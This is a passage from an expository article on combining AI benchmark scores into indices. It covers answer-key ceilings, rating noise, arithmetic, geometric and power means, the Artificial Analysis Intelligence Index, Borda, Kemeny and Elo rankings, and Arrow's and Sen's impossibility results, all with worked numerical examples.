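Tests of AI agents can have other flaws too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing agent that looks for incomplete instructions, required software that the task doesn't mention, and grading programs that are too limited. Each of these can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise complete, which lowers the ceiling just as a wrong answer key does.

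Audits need checking too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied audits that alter a benchmark's questions to see whether it measures what it should. They showed that technical details that readers can't see can produce an audit's conclusions.

In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Its results could affect the ECI, which combines 59 benchmarks but lowers the maximum score only for those with a known error rate. If two benchmarks have answer keys with the same error rate but only one has been audited, a model with the same raw score on both gets a higher rescaled score on the audited one.

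### Noise in ratings, measurements and relevance judgments

Many benchmarks compare a model's output with human ratings, for example of how similar two sentences are. Let a rating be $Y = T + E$, where $T$ is the average that a very large number of raters would give and $E$ is random error unrelated to $T$. The reliability $r$ of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from $T$. Even a model that predicts $T$ exactly has a correlation with the ratings of only

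$$\text{corr}(T,Y) = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(T)\,\text{Var}(Y)}} = \sqrt{r}$$

If the reliability is 0.81, the ceiling is 0.90, and a raw correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.80. The formula is exact for the Pearson correlation and approximate for Spearman.

Using the agreement between people as the ceiling sets it too low. Two equally reliable sets of ratings would correlate at only 0.81 in this example, because both contain noise. A model that correlates with the ratings at 0.85 would look superhuman while still being below the ceiling. Collecting more ratings per item raises the ceiling. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of 0.83, which raises the ceiling from 0.71 to 0.91.

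For regression, the ceiling on R squared is the share of variance that isn't noise. Suppose a courier's delivery times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and unpredictable traffic contributes a standard deviation of 10. The lowest possible RMSE is then 10 minutes, and R squared can't exceed 1 − 100/400 = 0.75. With the other formula from the previous section, 1 − RMSE/20, the ceiling is only 0.50. A model with an RMSE of 12 minutes scores 0.64 on the first formula and 0.40 on the second. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 0.85 and 0.80, which are much closer.

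Noise can be estimated from how much people disagree when several of them rate the same sentence. It is harder to estimate for something that happens only once, such as a delivery. In that case, the best model's error gives a lower bound on the ceiling, but nobody knows how much of that error a better model could remove.

In search benchmarks, assessors usually read only the pages that earlier systems ranked highly, and the metric counts unread pages as irrelevant. If a query has two equally good pages and the assessors have read only one, a perfect search system would rank that page first half the time and second the other half. Its expected nDCG@10 would be (1 + 0.63)/2, or about 0.82, instead of 1. A system that finds many good pages the earlier ones missed can lose more, so the metric may penalise a system for improving on them.

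### Human experts, reference solutions and the best model so far

Some tasks have no natural maximum. A video game may allow scores in the millions, and programmers can often make a piece of code a little faster. Builders then choose a reference performance and give it a score of 1.

Research on Atari games made human reference scores popular. The usual formula is BIG-bench's, with random play as the low score and a human player's score as the high one. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points and a professional tester 31.8, while DeepMind's 2015 DQN program scored 401.2. Its human-normalised score was therefore (401.2 − 1.7)/(31.8 − 1.7), or 13.3. On Montezuma's Revenge, which requires exploration, it scored 0. The average of these two results is 6.6, far above the human level of 1, even though DQN couldn't play one of the games at all.

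A human reference also depends on which humans take the test. In 2025, Epoch AI had teams of people compete on a small part of FrontierMath. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems and that 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Its score is 1.16 if the average team's result is set to 1, and 0.63 if the combined result of all teams is set to 1. Epoch estimates that the most informative human baseline for the whole benchmark is 30% to 50%, which would put the same 22% between 0.44 and 0.73.

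RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from the research organisation METR, uses a reference solution instead. The starting code scores 0, and a strong solution written by METR scores 1. This reference is easier to reproduce than a sample of people, but it is not a ceiling, since human experts matched or beat it in 24% of their eight-hour attempts. Scores also depend on how hard the author worked on the reference solution, which can differ from task to task.

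A third choice is to divide every score by that of the best model so far. This requires no human testing, but each new leader changes the scores of all earlier models. If the record rises from 0.50 to 1.00, the normalized score of a model with a raw score of 0.40 falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The record holder always gets 1, so a chart of the best models over time is flat however fast they improve.

A new best score can reverse the ranking of two older models. In the following example, the best score on benchmark Y stays at 0.80 while the best score on benchmark X doubles.

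| | Raw score on X | Raw score on Y | Average when the best on X is 0.50 | Average when the best on X is 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.650 | 0.450 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.500 |

Model A leads at first because each raw point on X counts for more. The new record halves the weight of those points, and Model B moves ahead. An index meant to track progress over years should therefore use an estimated ceiling or a fixed reference.

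### Scores near the top

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026, according to a Chinese news report by 李 (2026), *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. The private part of the tier has 41 problems, so this score means 40 correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19% on the old version, or about 32% after correction for faulty problems. Later in September, henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported that Astra had also solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved. These results are good evidence that the revised tier's ceiling is close to 100%, since a model is unlikely to match an answer key that is wrong.

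A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer show which is better. Small tests reach this point early. If a model gets 40 of 41 problems right, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from about 87% to almost 100%, so a model that gets 38 right isn't clearly weaker. Doubtful labels make top scores even harder to compare. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that a second labeller checked the 1,065 items of a test set and disagreed with 3.5% of the labels, so scores within 3.5 points of 100% on that test can't be distinguished from a perfect score.

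A score at the ceiling shows that a model can do those tasks under the conditions of the test, but it sets only a lower limit on the model's ability, so a Bayesian fit needs further assumptions to place a perfect score. Harder problems can show how much room for improvement is left. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were open as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%.

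The test conditions can also determine whether a benchmark looks saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the organisation that runs the benchmark got this score with one piece of software connecting the model to the test, but got 62.7% with its standard software. An index that uses the higher score treats the benchmark as solved, although the lower score would leave more than a third of the scale for better models.

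A near-perfect score in one field also does not imply a lead in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares ECI scores computed for separate fields. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

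## Averages of rescaled scores

Once every benchmark has a zero and a top, the simplest index is the average of the rescaled scores. Builders often give all benchmarks equal weight because they have no reason to favour any of them. But rescaling works as a second set of weights. Let $x_j$ be a model's raw score on benchmark $j$, $a_j$ the raw score that becomes 0, $b_j$ the number of raw points in one rescaled unit, and $w_j$ the stated weight. The index $I$ and the gap between models A and B are

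$$I=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{x_j-a_j}{b_j} \qquad\text{and}\qquad I_A-I_B=\sum_j \frac{w_j}{b_j}\,(x_{Aj}-x_{Bj})$$

As with correction for chance, the zero points $a_j$ cancel out of the gap, but the divisors $b_j$ remain. Halving a benchmark's divisor has the same effect as doubling its stated weight.

### How the spread of scores becomes a weight

Suppose models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on one benchmark and 20 points on another, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. In an equally weighted average, the second benchmark accounts for 400/404, or 99%, of the variance, so it almost entirely determines how the models rank.

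Two common remedies give every benchmark the same spread. Min-max scaling sets the worst entry to 0 and the best to 1, so $b_j$ is the range of the scores. Z-scores subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The two methods can disagree about which model is better, as in this example with five models and two equally weighted benchmarks:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Average, min-max | Average, z-scores |
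|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 0.875 | 0.848 |
| Model B | 69 | 70 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| Model C | 75 | 30 | 0.450 | −0.149 |
| Model D | 75 | 30 | 0.450 | −0.149 |
| Model E | 30 | 30 | 0.000 | −1.383 |

Model A leads B by 11 points on X and trails by 10 on Y, so A has the higher average if a point on X counts for more than 10/11, or 0.91, of a point on Y. Under min-max scaling it counts for 0.80, because the ranges are 50 and 40, so B leads. Under z-scores it counts for 0.96, because the standard deviations are 18.2 and 17.4, so A leads. The methods disagree because model E's low score on X stretches the range more than the standard deviation. Without E, A would lead under both methods.

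Equal spread isn't always desirable either. If every model scores between 97% and 99% on a saturated benchmark, the gaps between models may be mostly noise, but z-scores give them as much weight as the gaps on an unsolved benchmark.

Under both methods, new entries can change the divisors, so the economist Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, considers such indices unsuitable for comparisons over time. Fixed reference values, such as a chance baseline and an estimated ceiling, still determine the weights, but they do so before anyone knows which models will benefit.

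### Averages that survive a change of units

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they wanted one number for a computer's speed on several programs. A common method was to divide each running time by that of a reference machine and average the ratios. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, computer 1 takes 1 second on the first program and 1,000 on the second, while computer 2 takes 10 and 100. With computer 1 as the reference, computer 2's ratios are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05. With computer 2 as the reference, computer 1's ratios are 0.1 and 10, which have the same average, so each computer appears to take about five times as long as the other.

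Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for such ratios. This is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers. If $r_j$ is the reference machine's time on program $j$, then

$$\left(\prod_j \frac{x_j}{r_j}\right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left(\prod_j x_j\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_j r_j\right)^{1/n}}$$

The denominator is the same for every machine, so the choice of reference can't affect their order. Switching from seconds to minutes also multiplies every machine's mean by the same factor. By this measure, the two computers are equally fast.

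Smith objected that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Computer 1 needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs and computer 2 needs 110, so anyone who has to run both should prefer computer 2. Smith advises adding up the times first and comparing the total with a reference machine's afterwards. AI benchmarks rarely have a meaningful total, since the number of parcels sorted correctly can't be added to hours of delivery error. Even so, an average can rank systems in the same order whatever the units and still give the wrong order for a particular purpose.

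*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) shows which indices still rank things in the same order when the units of their variables change. The paper is about pollution, where some variables are masses and others temperatures. The table gives Welsch's summary of the main results for continuous indices that rise whenever any of their variables rises.

| What can change separately for each variable | Index that keeps its order |
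|---|---|
| The unit, but not the zero (masses) | weighted geometric mean |
| The zero, but not the unit | weighted arithmetic mean |
| Both the zero and the unit (temperatures) | none |

In the last case, an index is possible only without the requirement that it rise with every variable, and even then it can only follow one variable and ignore the others. The same holds for combining one mass with one temperature, which Welsch points out some water quality indices try to do.

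The geometric mean therefore needs ratio scales, with a true zero and positive scores. In the courier example from the first section, multiplying each model's accuracy by its Spearman correlation and dividing by its RMSE in hours gives 0.80 × 0.70/0.50 = 1.12 for model A and 0.75 × 0.65/0.45 = 1.08 for model B, and taking cube roots keeps the order. Measuring errors in minutes divides both products by 60, so A still leads. But rescaling the Spearman correlations to run from 0 to 1, by adding 1 and halving the result, changes the products to 1.36 for A and 1.375 for B, which puts B ahead.

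Most AI metrics don't meet these conditions. Running time does, and so does RMSE as long as no model is perfect. The Matthews and Spearman correlations and R squared can all be negative. Raw accuracy is almost always positive, but correcting it for chance to give it a more meaningful zero makes some scores zero or negative.

Scores just above chance also cause problems for a geometric mean. On a two-option test, raw scores of 52% and 54% become 0.04 and 0.08 after rescaling. The two-point difference could easily be luck, but because it doubles the rescaled score, it raises the geometric mean as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.90 on another benchmark.

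Even when scores have a true zero, an index's builders must choose whether to compare accuracies or error rates. A model that improves from 98% to 99% has raised its accuracy by about 1% and halved its error rate. This hardly changes a geometric mean of accuracies, but a geometric mean based on error rates treats it as a twofold improvement on that benchmark.

### Can ranking metrics be averaged at all?

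As the first section described, search researchers disagree about whether ranking metrics have the equal steps that an arithmetic mean requires. Reciprocal rank, for example, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. Moving that result from second place to first raises the score by 0.5, as much as moving it from infinitely far down the list to second place.

Suppose system P ranks the first relevant result first for one query and fifth for another, while system Q ranks it second for both. P's average reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and Q's is 0.5. Ferrante and colleagues would replace the metric's values with equally spaced ones. For a list of ten results, first place would then score 1.0, second 0.9 and fifth 0.6. P's average becomes 0.8 and Q's becomes 0.9, which puts Q ahead.

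Moffat imagines a search company that finds its users value a page of results at 1 cent if the first relevant result is at the top, half a cent if it is second, a third of a cent if third, and so on. For those users, P's two pages are worth 1.2 cents and Q's 1 cent, and equal spacing would hide this difference. Moffat also notes that the first days of the months are unevenly spaced, although time is on an interval scale.

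In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) replied that the formal theory of measurement builds interval scales from equally spaced objects in the real world, and that Moffat had missed the idea of meaningfulness. *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) continued the debate with a further case for reciprocal rank.

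Equally spaced metric values may not represent equally large gains for the user, so equal spacing replaces one assumption about value with another. But few index builders have done research like the imaginary company's, and without it they can't say whether P or Q deserves the higher score. If they include reciprocal rank in the index, a formula designed for another purpose determines which one scores higher.

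### Compensation and the AGI score

The choice between arithmetic and geometric means also determines how much a high score on one benchmark can compensate for a low one on another. In an arithmetic mean with equal weights, a ten-point gain on any benchmark cancels a ten-point loss on any other. In a geometric mean, the effect of a small gain depends on its size relative to the starting score, so one point gained at 30 is worth about as much as three points gained at 90. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, give the United Nations' Human Development Index as an example of an index that switched from arithmetic to geometric averaging. They note that the geometric version penalizes uneven profiles.

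A prominent AI example is the artificial general intelligence (AGI) score from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper counts an AI as AGI if its thinking skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. The score gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, weighting them equally to reward breadth.

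| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory, storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory, retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The totals are arithmetic means in percent. The geometric mean is 0 for both models because each has at least one zero, so it shows no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities. Without memory storage, GPT-5's geometric mean is 58%, not far below the arithmetic mean of 63% for the same nine abilities.

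Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points towards AGI for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain anything new can count as generally intelligent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to vary the amount of compensation. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_i$, the power mean with exponent $p$ is

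$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

$M_p$ is the arithmetic mean at $p=1$ and the harmonic mean at $p=-1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

To avoid a geometric mean of 0, Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one in a million and gets 16% for GPT-5, using scores that total 58 instead of the published 57. The result depends heavily on the floor. With the published scores, a floor of one in a million gives 15%, one in a thousand gives 31% and one in a hundred gives 39%, although no memory test can distinguish between these three values.

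The average over $p$ is less sensitive, and without any floor it would be about 22% for GPT-5. But a single zero lowers it sharply, because $M_p$ is then zero for every $p$ up to 0, which is half the range. A model with perfect scores on nine abilities and a zero on the tenth would get 36%, compared with 90% from the arithmetic mean.

Fourati supports the stricter measure by pointing out that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. This is weak evidence because the two percentages have no common unit and a different range of $p$ would have changed the 24%.

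How much a high score in one ability should make up for a low score in another depends on the work. Skill at mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory in an assistant that has to remember last month's decisions, but that kind of memory hardly matters for a single proof. The software around a model can matter too. Reynolds notes that many models rely on long inputs or external retrieval in place of lasting memory, and Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, when it runs in software that lets it act as an agent. If such software raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30%, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0 to 54%.

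### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used index that is a weighted arithmetic mean. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories and combines nine benchmarks:

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Score that enters the average |
|---|---|---|---|
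| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | rescaled Elo rating |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | share of objectives met; 0 for a task with a rule violation |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | share of attempts that meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | rubric score; 0 after failing an essential check |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | share of attempts that pass every test |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | share of attempts that pass every test |
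| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | accuracy |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 10% + 5% | accuracy; 1 minus hallucination rate |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | accuracy |

None of the nine benchmarks is multiple-choice, so guessing has little effect on the scores. Within a task, one serious mistake can cancel everything a model did right, as when an agent breaks a rule in AutomationBench-AA. But high scores on one benchmark can fully offset low scores on another, so a model that often breaks rules can make up for it by doing better on physics questions.

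AA-Briefcase tests long office projects and scores models by an Elo rating, a number estimated from comparisons between pairs of models. Such ratings have no natural zero or top. Artificial Analysis converts them with

$$\text{score}=\text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000}\right)$$

where "clamp" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting anchors the scale with a rating of 1000, which becomes 0.25. A gain of 100 rating points adds 0.05 to the score and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to an index that runs from 0 to 100. A model could gain the same amount with 5 percentage points on FrontierCode or 7.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This exchange rate comes from the divisor of 2000. A divisor of 1000 would have doubled the value of a rating point.

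Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. This keeps old index values stable, but models added at different times may have ratings from different rounds of estimation. The company may also change the conversion as models improve, which would change the effective weight of AA-Briefcase while its stated weight stays at 15%.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, has a net score that adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for refusals, so it can be negative. For the index, Artificial Analysis replaces this score with accuracy and 1 minus the hallucination rate, neither of which can be negative. A model that declines every question has a net score of 0, but it gets the full 5 index points for the second measure because it never hallucinates.

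The choice of questions also affects how much a benchmark counts in the index. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, and the hard subset leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. If two models both solve all 30, leaving those problems out multiplies the gap between the models' benchmark scores by 70/40, or 1.75. Keeping all 70 problems and raising the benchmark's weight from 10% to 17.5% would have increased the gap's contribution to the index by the same factor.

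Artificial Analysis also offers indices for particular professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights reflect how often each capability appears in a field's real tasks. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to AA-Briefcase and 25% to questions on business knowledge. The weights therefore have a basis outside the benchmarks, but frequency is an imperfect guide to value, because a mistake in an accountant's rarest task may do the most harm. The divisors still affect how much each benchmark counts.

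### Sensitivity analysis over weights

A snapshot by the machine-learning writer Raschka shows how much the weights can affect a total. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category, for a total of 26.0. The total would be 29.0 if knowledge work had a weight of 40% and the other categories 20% each, and 23.4 if science had the 40% weight instead. The geometric mean of the four categories is 23.7.

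A change in one model's total may not change its rank, because other models' totals move too. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends testing the whole ranking. Builders list the choices they could reasonably have made differently, such as the weights, the normalisation, the type of mean and the set of indicators. They then recompute the index many times with random combinations of these choices and report the range of ranks for each entry. Sensitivity analysis in the narrow sense then estimates how much of the variation comes from each choice. For changes over time, Welsch similarly proposes computing many indices and counting how many show an improvement.

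The five-model example at the start of this section needs no simulation. Model A leads B if benchmark X has a weight above 53% under min-max scaling, or above 49% under z-scores. If every weight from 40% to 60% is equally plausible, A leads in 34% of cases under min-max scaling and 56% under z-scores. If the two methods are also equally plausible, A leads in 45% of cases, so publishing either model as the winner would be misleading.

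The result depends on which weights the builder considers plausible. If the builder allows every possible weighting, a model that leads on only one benchmark can come first. A narrow range of weights makes almost any ranking look robust. Builders should choose the range before they see the results. They should also publish the benchmark scores so that readers with other priorities can apply their own weights.

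## Ranks, win rates and paired comparisons

Every average in the previous section implies an exchange rate between benchmarks, but ranks seem not to need one. In the courier example, model A ranks first on accuracy and Spearman correlation, and model B ranks first on delivery error, whether the error is measured in hours or minutes. The index builder treats each benchmark's ranking as a vote on which models are better and counts the votes.

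The drawback of ranks is that they discard the size of every gap between scores, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40 points.

### Win rate and Borda count

Suppose we test $m$ models on $n$ benchmarks, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, with 1 for the best. The Borda count $B_i$ is the number of models that model $i$ beats on each benchmark, summed over the benchmarks. The mean win rate $W_i$ is the share of other models it beats on each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks.

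$$B_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}(m-r_{ij}) \qquad W_i=\frac{B_i}{n\,(m-1)}$$

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two differ only by a constant factor, so they produce the same ranking if every model has been tested on every benchmark.

Borda counts and win rates still weigh gains on one benchmark against gains on another, and the implicit weights depend on how closely the models' scores are bunched. If ten models score between 70% and 71% on one benchmark, a model that moves from just below them to just above them gains ten Borda points for an improvement of about one percentage point. On another benchmark, the same model could improve from 30% to 60% and gain no points because no other model scores in between. Win rates also can't be used to track progress, because their average over all models is always one half, however much the models improve, and an old model's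 win rate falls as stronger ones are added.

The other entries can even decide which of two models comes first. In this example, three benchmarks rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A:

| | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three benchmarks with the order A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two benchmarks with the order B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** | **2** |
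| Total after C withdraws | 3 | 2 | |

B wins by 7 to 6, but if C withdraws, A beats B by 3 to 2, even though the scores of A and B haven't changed. C finishes directly behind B on all five benchmarks, as a slightly weaker version of B would. B's developer could therefore move B into first place by entering such a version, without improving B.

### Kemeny ranking

The Kemeny ranking is the order that disagrees least with the benchmarks. Let $d(\sigma_j,\sigma)$ be the number of pairs of models that benchmark $j$'s ranking $\sigma_j$ and a candidate ranking $\sigma$ put in opposite orders. The Kemeny ranking is then

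$$\sigma^*=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d(\sigma_j,\sigma)$$

In the example, the order A, B, C disagrees with two benchmarks on two pairs each, for a total of 4 disagreements. Borda's order, B, A, C, has 5, so the Kemeny ranking puts A first. A model that beats each of the others on a majority of benchmarks, as A does here, always comes first in the Kemeny ranking.

Finding the order with the least total disagreement with the rankings being combined is hard, because 20 models have more than two quintillion possible orders and no known method is fast in every case. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the Borda count as an approximation. The Borda order's total disagreement is at most five times the minimum.

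The order of two models in a Kemeny ranking can also depend on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, describe nine tasks that rank three models. Four tasks rank them A > B > C, three rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > A > B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Kemeny ranking is A > B > C, with 10 pairwise disagreements, but removing B puts C above A. Under Borda count, A and B tie in this example, but adding a fourth model directly behind B on all nine tasks puts B ahead of A by 19 to 16.

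### Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings

People who compare chatbots often give no scores at all. They read two answers and say which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such votes into one strength $\theta_i$ per model, and Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve with different units:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Chess federations update the ratings after each game with $R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(S_i-P_i)$, where $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $P_i$ is the expected result and $K$ sets the step size. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the games. A Bradley-Terry fit avoids this by using all the comparisons at once.

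These ratings reflect how often one model beats another but not by how much. They have no fixed zero point, because adding 100 to every rating changes no prediction. Epoch AI leaves benchmarks with Elo-style scores out of the ECI. Because the ratings give each model a single strength, they also can't represent a circle like the one in Zhang and Hardt's example.

Benchmark results can also be treated as games, with each benchmark supplying one game for every pair of models. A Bradley-Terry fit to the five-benchmark example rates B 53 Elo points above A, which implies that B wins 58% of their games, although B won only two of five. Without C, A is 70 points ahead. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks models by total wins, as the Borda count does, so removing C reverses the order of A and B under both methods.

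Some leaderboards report the fit as scores that explicitly depend on which models are included. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, scores each model on its HUMAINE leaderboard by the points it would be expected to earn in a round robin, where each model plays every other model once and gets 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie. With 27 models, the maximum score is 26. Adding a 28th would raise the scores of all the others, and the models most likely to beat it would gain the most.

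*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers. Developers that had released more models there tended to have a higher top score. Part of the reason may be that large developers build both more and better models. The highest of several noisy ratings is also higher on average than a single rating, even if all the models are equally good.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

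Could a cleverer rule avoid these reversals? The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty is general. In terms of benchmarks, suppose that at least two benchmarks each rank at least three models. No rule for combining their rankings meets all five of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of benchmark rankings.
2. The result is a complete ranking without circles.
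3. If every benchmark ranks A above B, so does the result. This is the Pareto condition.
4. The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each benchmark orders A and B. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. No single benchmark always decides the result, whatever the others show.

In Arrow's fourth condition, the list of models stays fixed while the benchmarks' rankings of the other models change. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for leaderboards, where models are added and removed.

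In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's theorem from ranks to the scores themselves. The impossibility remains even if every metric is an interval scale, as long as the units of different metrics can't be compared. The result must then stay the same when someone changes the zero or the unit of any one metric.

Suppose A scores 0.80 on a benchmark and B scores 0.75. Changing the scale's zero and unit can turn these scores into 0.9 and 0.1, or into any other two numbers in the same order. Under the fourth condition, the comparison of A with B may depend only on these two scores, so the only information left is that A's is higher. The rule can therefore use only ranks, and Arrow's theorem applies.

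A's lead over B could be measured against a third model. If C scores 0.70, A's lead over B is half its lead over C, whatever the unit. An interval scale preserves this information, but the fourth condition rules out using it. Z-scores and min-max scaling do use it, so new entries can change the order under those methods. Ebert and Welsch's negative result for variables whose zeros and units can both change arises from the same obstacle.

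### Which condition to give up

An index has to break at least one of Arrow's conditions or assume that units can be compared.

| What the designer gives up | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of rankings | majority vote, where the rankings have a suitable structure | a new model may break the structure |
| A complete ranking without circles | dominance | some pairs stay undecided |
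| The Pareto condition | an order fixed in advance | the index ignores the results |
| Independence of other models | Borda, win rate, Kemeny, z-scores | entries can reverse the order of other models |
| No deciding benchmark | ranking by one benchmark | the other benchmarks don't count |
| Units that can't be compared | average on fixed scales | somebody has to set the rates of exchange |

Nobody would want an index that ranks a model below one it beats on every benchmark, and if one benchmark always decides the ranking, the others are redundant. The other four options are viable.

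Giving up independence does little harm when someone chooses once from a fixed list of models, but, like min-max scaling, it is a poor choice for an index that tracks progress over years. A possible remedy is to compute every model's win rate against a frozen panel of reference models. New models then can't affect one another's scores, but the choice of panel determines how much a gain on one benchmark offsets a loss on another, and all models that beat the whole panel get the same score.

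For tracking progress, comparing units across benchmarks seems better than using ranks. A chance baseline and a ceiling, the scores of a guesser and a perfect solver, provide a scale that doesn't change with the set of models being compared. The designer still has to justify treating the distance between them as equally valuable on every benchmark, or assign different weights.

The first option, restricting the possible rankings, depends on how real metrics rank models. Gordienko and colleagues use single-peakedness, which requires that the models can be lined up, for example from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting then never produces a cycle and meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

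### Evidence from benchmarks

Colombo and colleagues tested Borda-type rankings on simulated and real scores. In the simulation, they scored 20 systems with a known true order on 20 tasks, then reversed the order on some of the tasks. Ranking by mean score put over 75% of pairs in the wrong order after 2 to 5 tasks were reversed, depending on how clear the true order was. A two-step Borda count, which combines ranks within each task and then across tasks, reached that error rate only after 10 or 11. The comparison probably favors ranks, because the gaps between systems were at least as large on the reversed tasks as on the others, and larger in most settings, which gives the reversed tasks extra weight in a mean.

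On real leaderboards, the choice made less difference. Mean score and Borda count put the same system first in all three collections of language tasks. The two rankings ordered about 4% of pairs differently among the 105 systems on GLUE, and about 9% among the 15 on XTREME, a multilingual collection. One XTREME system was third by mean score and sixth by Borda count.

Colombo and colleagues also ranked systems question by question in nine other datasets, mostly about evaluating generated text. In eight of the nine, the mean, the two-step Borda count and a one-step Borda count each put a different system first. Borda rankings changed less than rankings by mean when the researchers dropped tasks at random. This stability is an advantage, but a stable ranking can still weight the tasks in a way that doesn't suit any user.

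Zhang and Hardt measured how much the stability of a ranking depends on the diversity of its tasks. They defined diversity as how much the order of the models differs between tasks, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. They measured instability as the largest disturbance to the ranking they could produce with a change that should be irrelevant.

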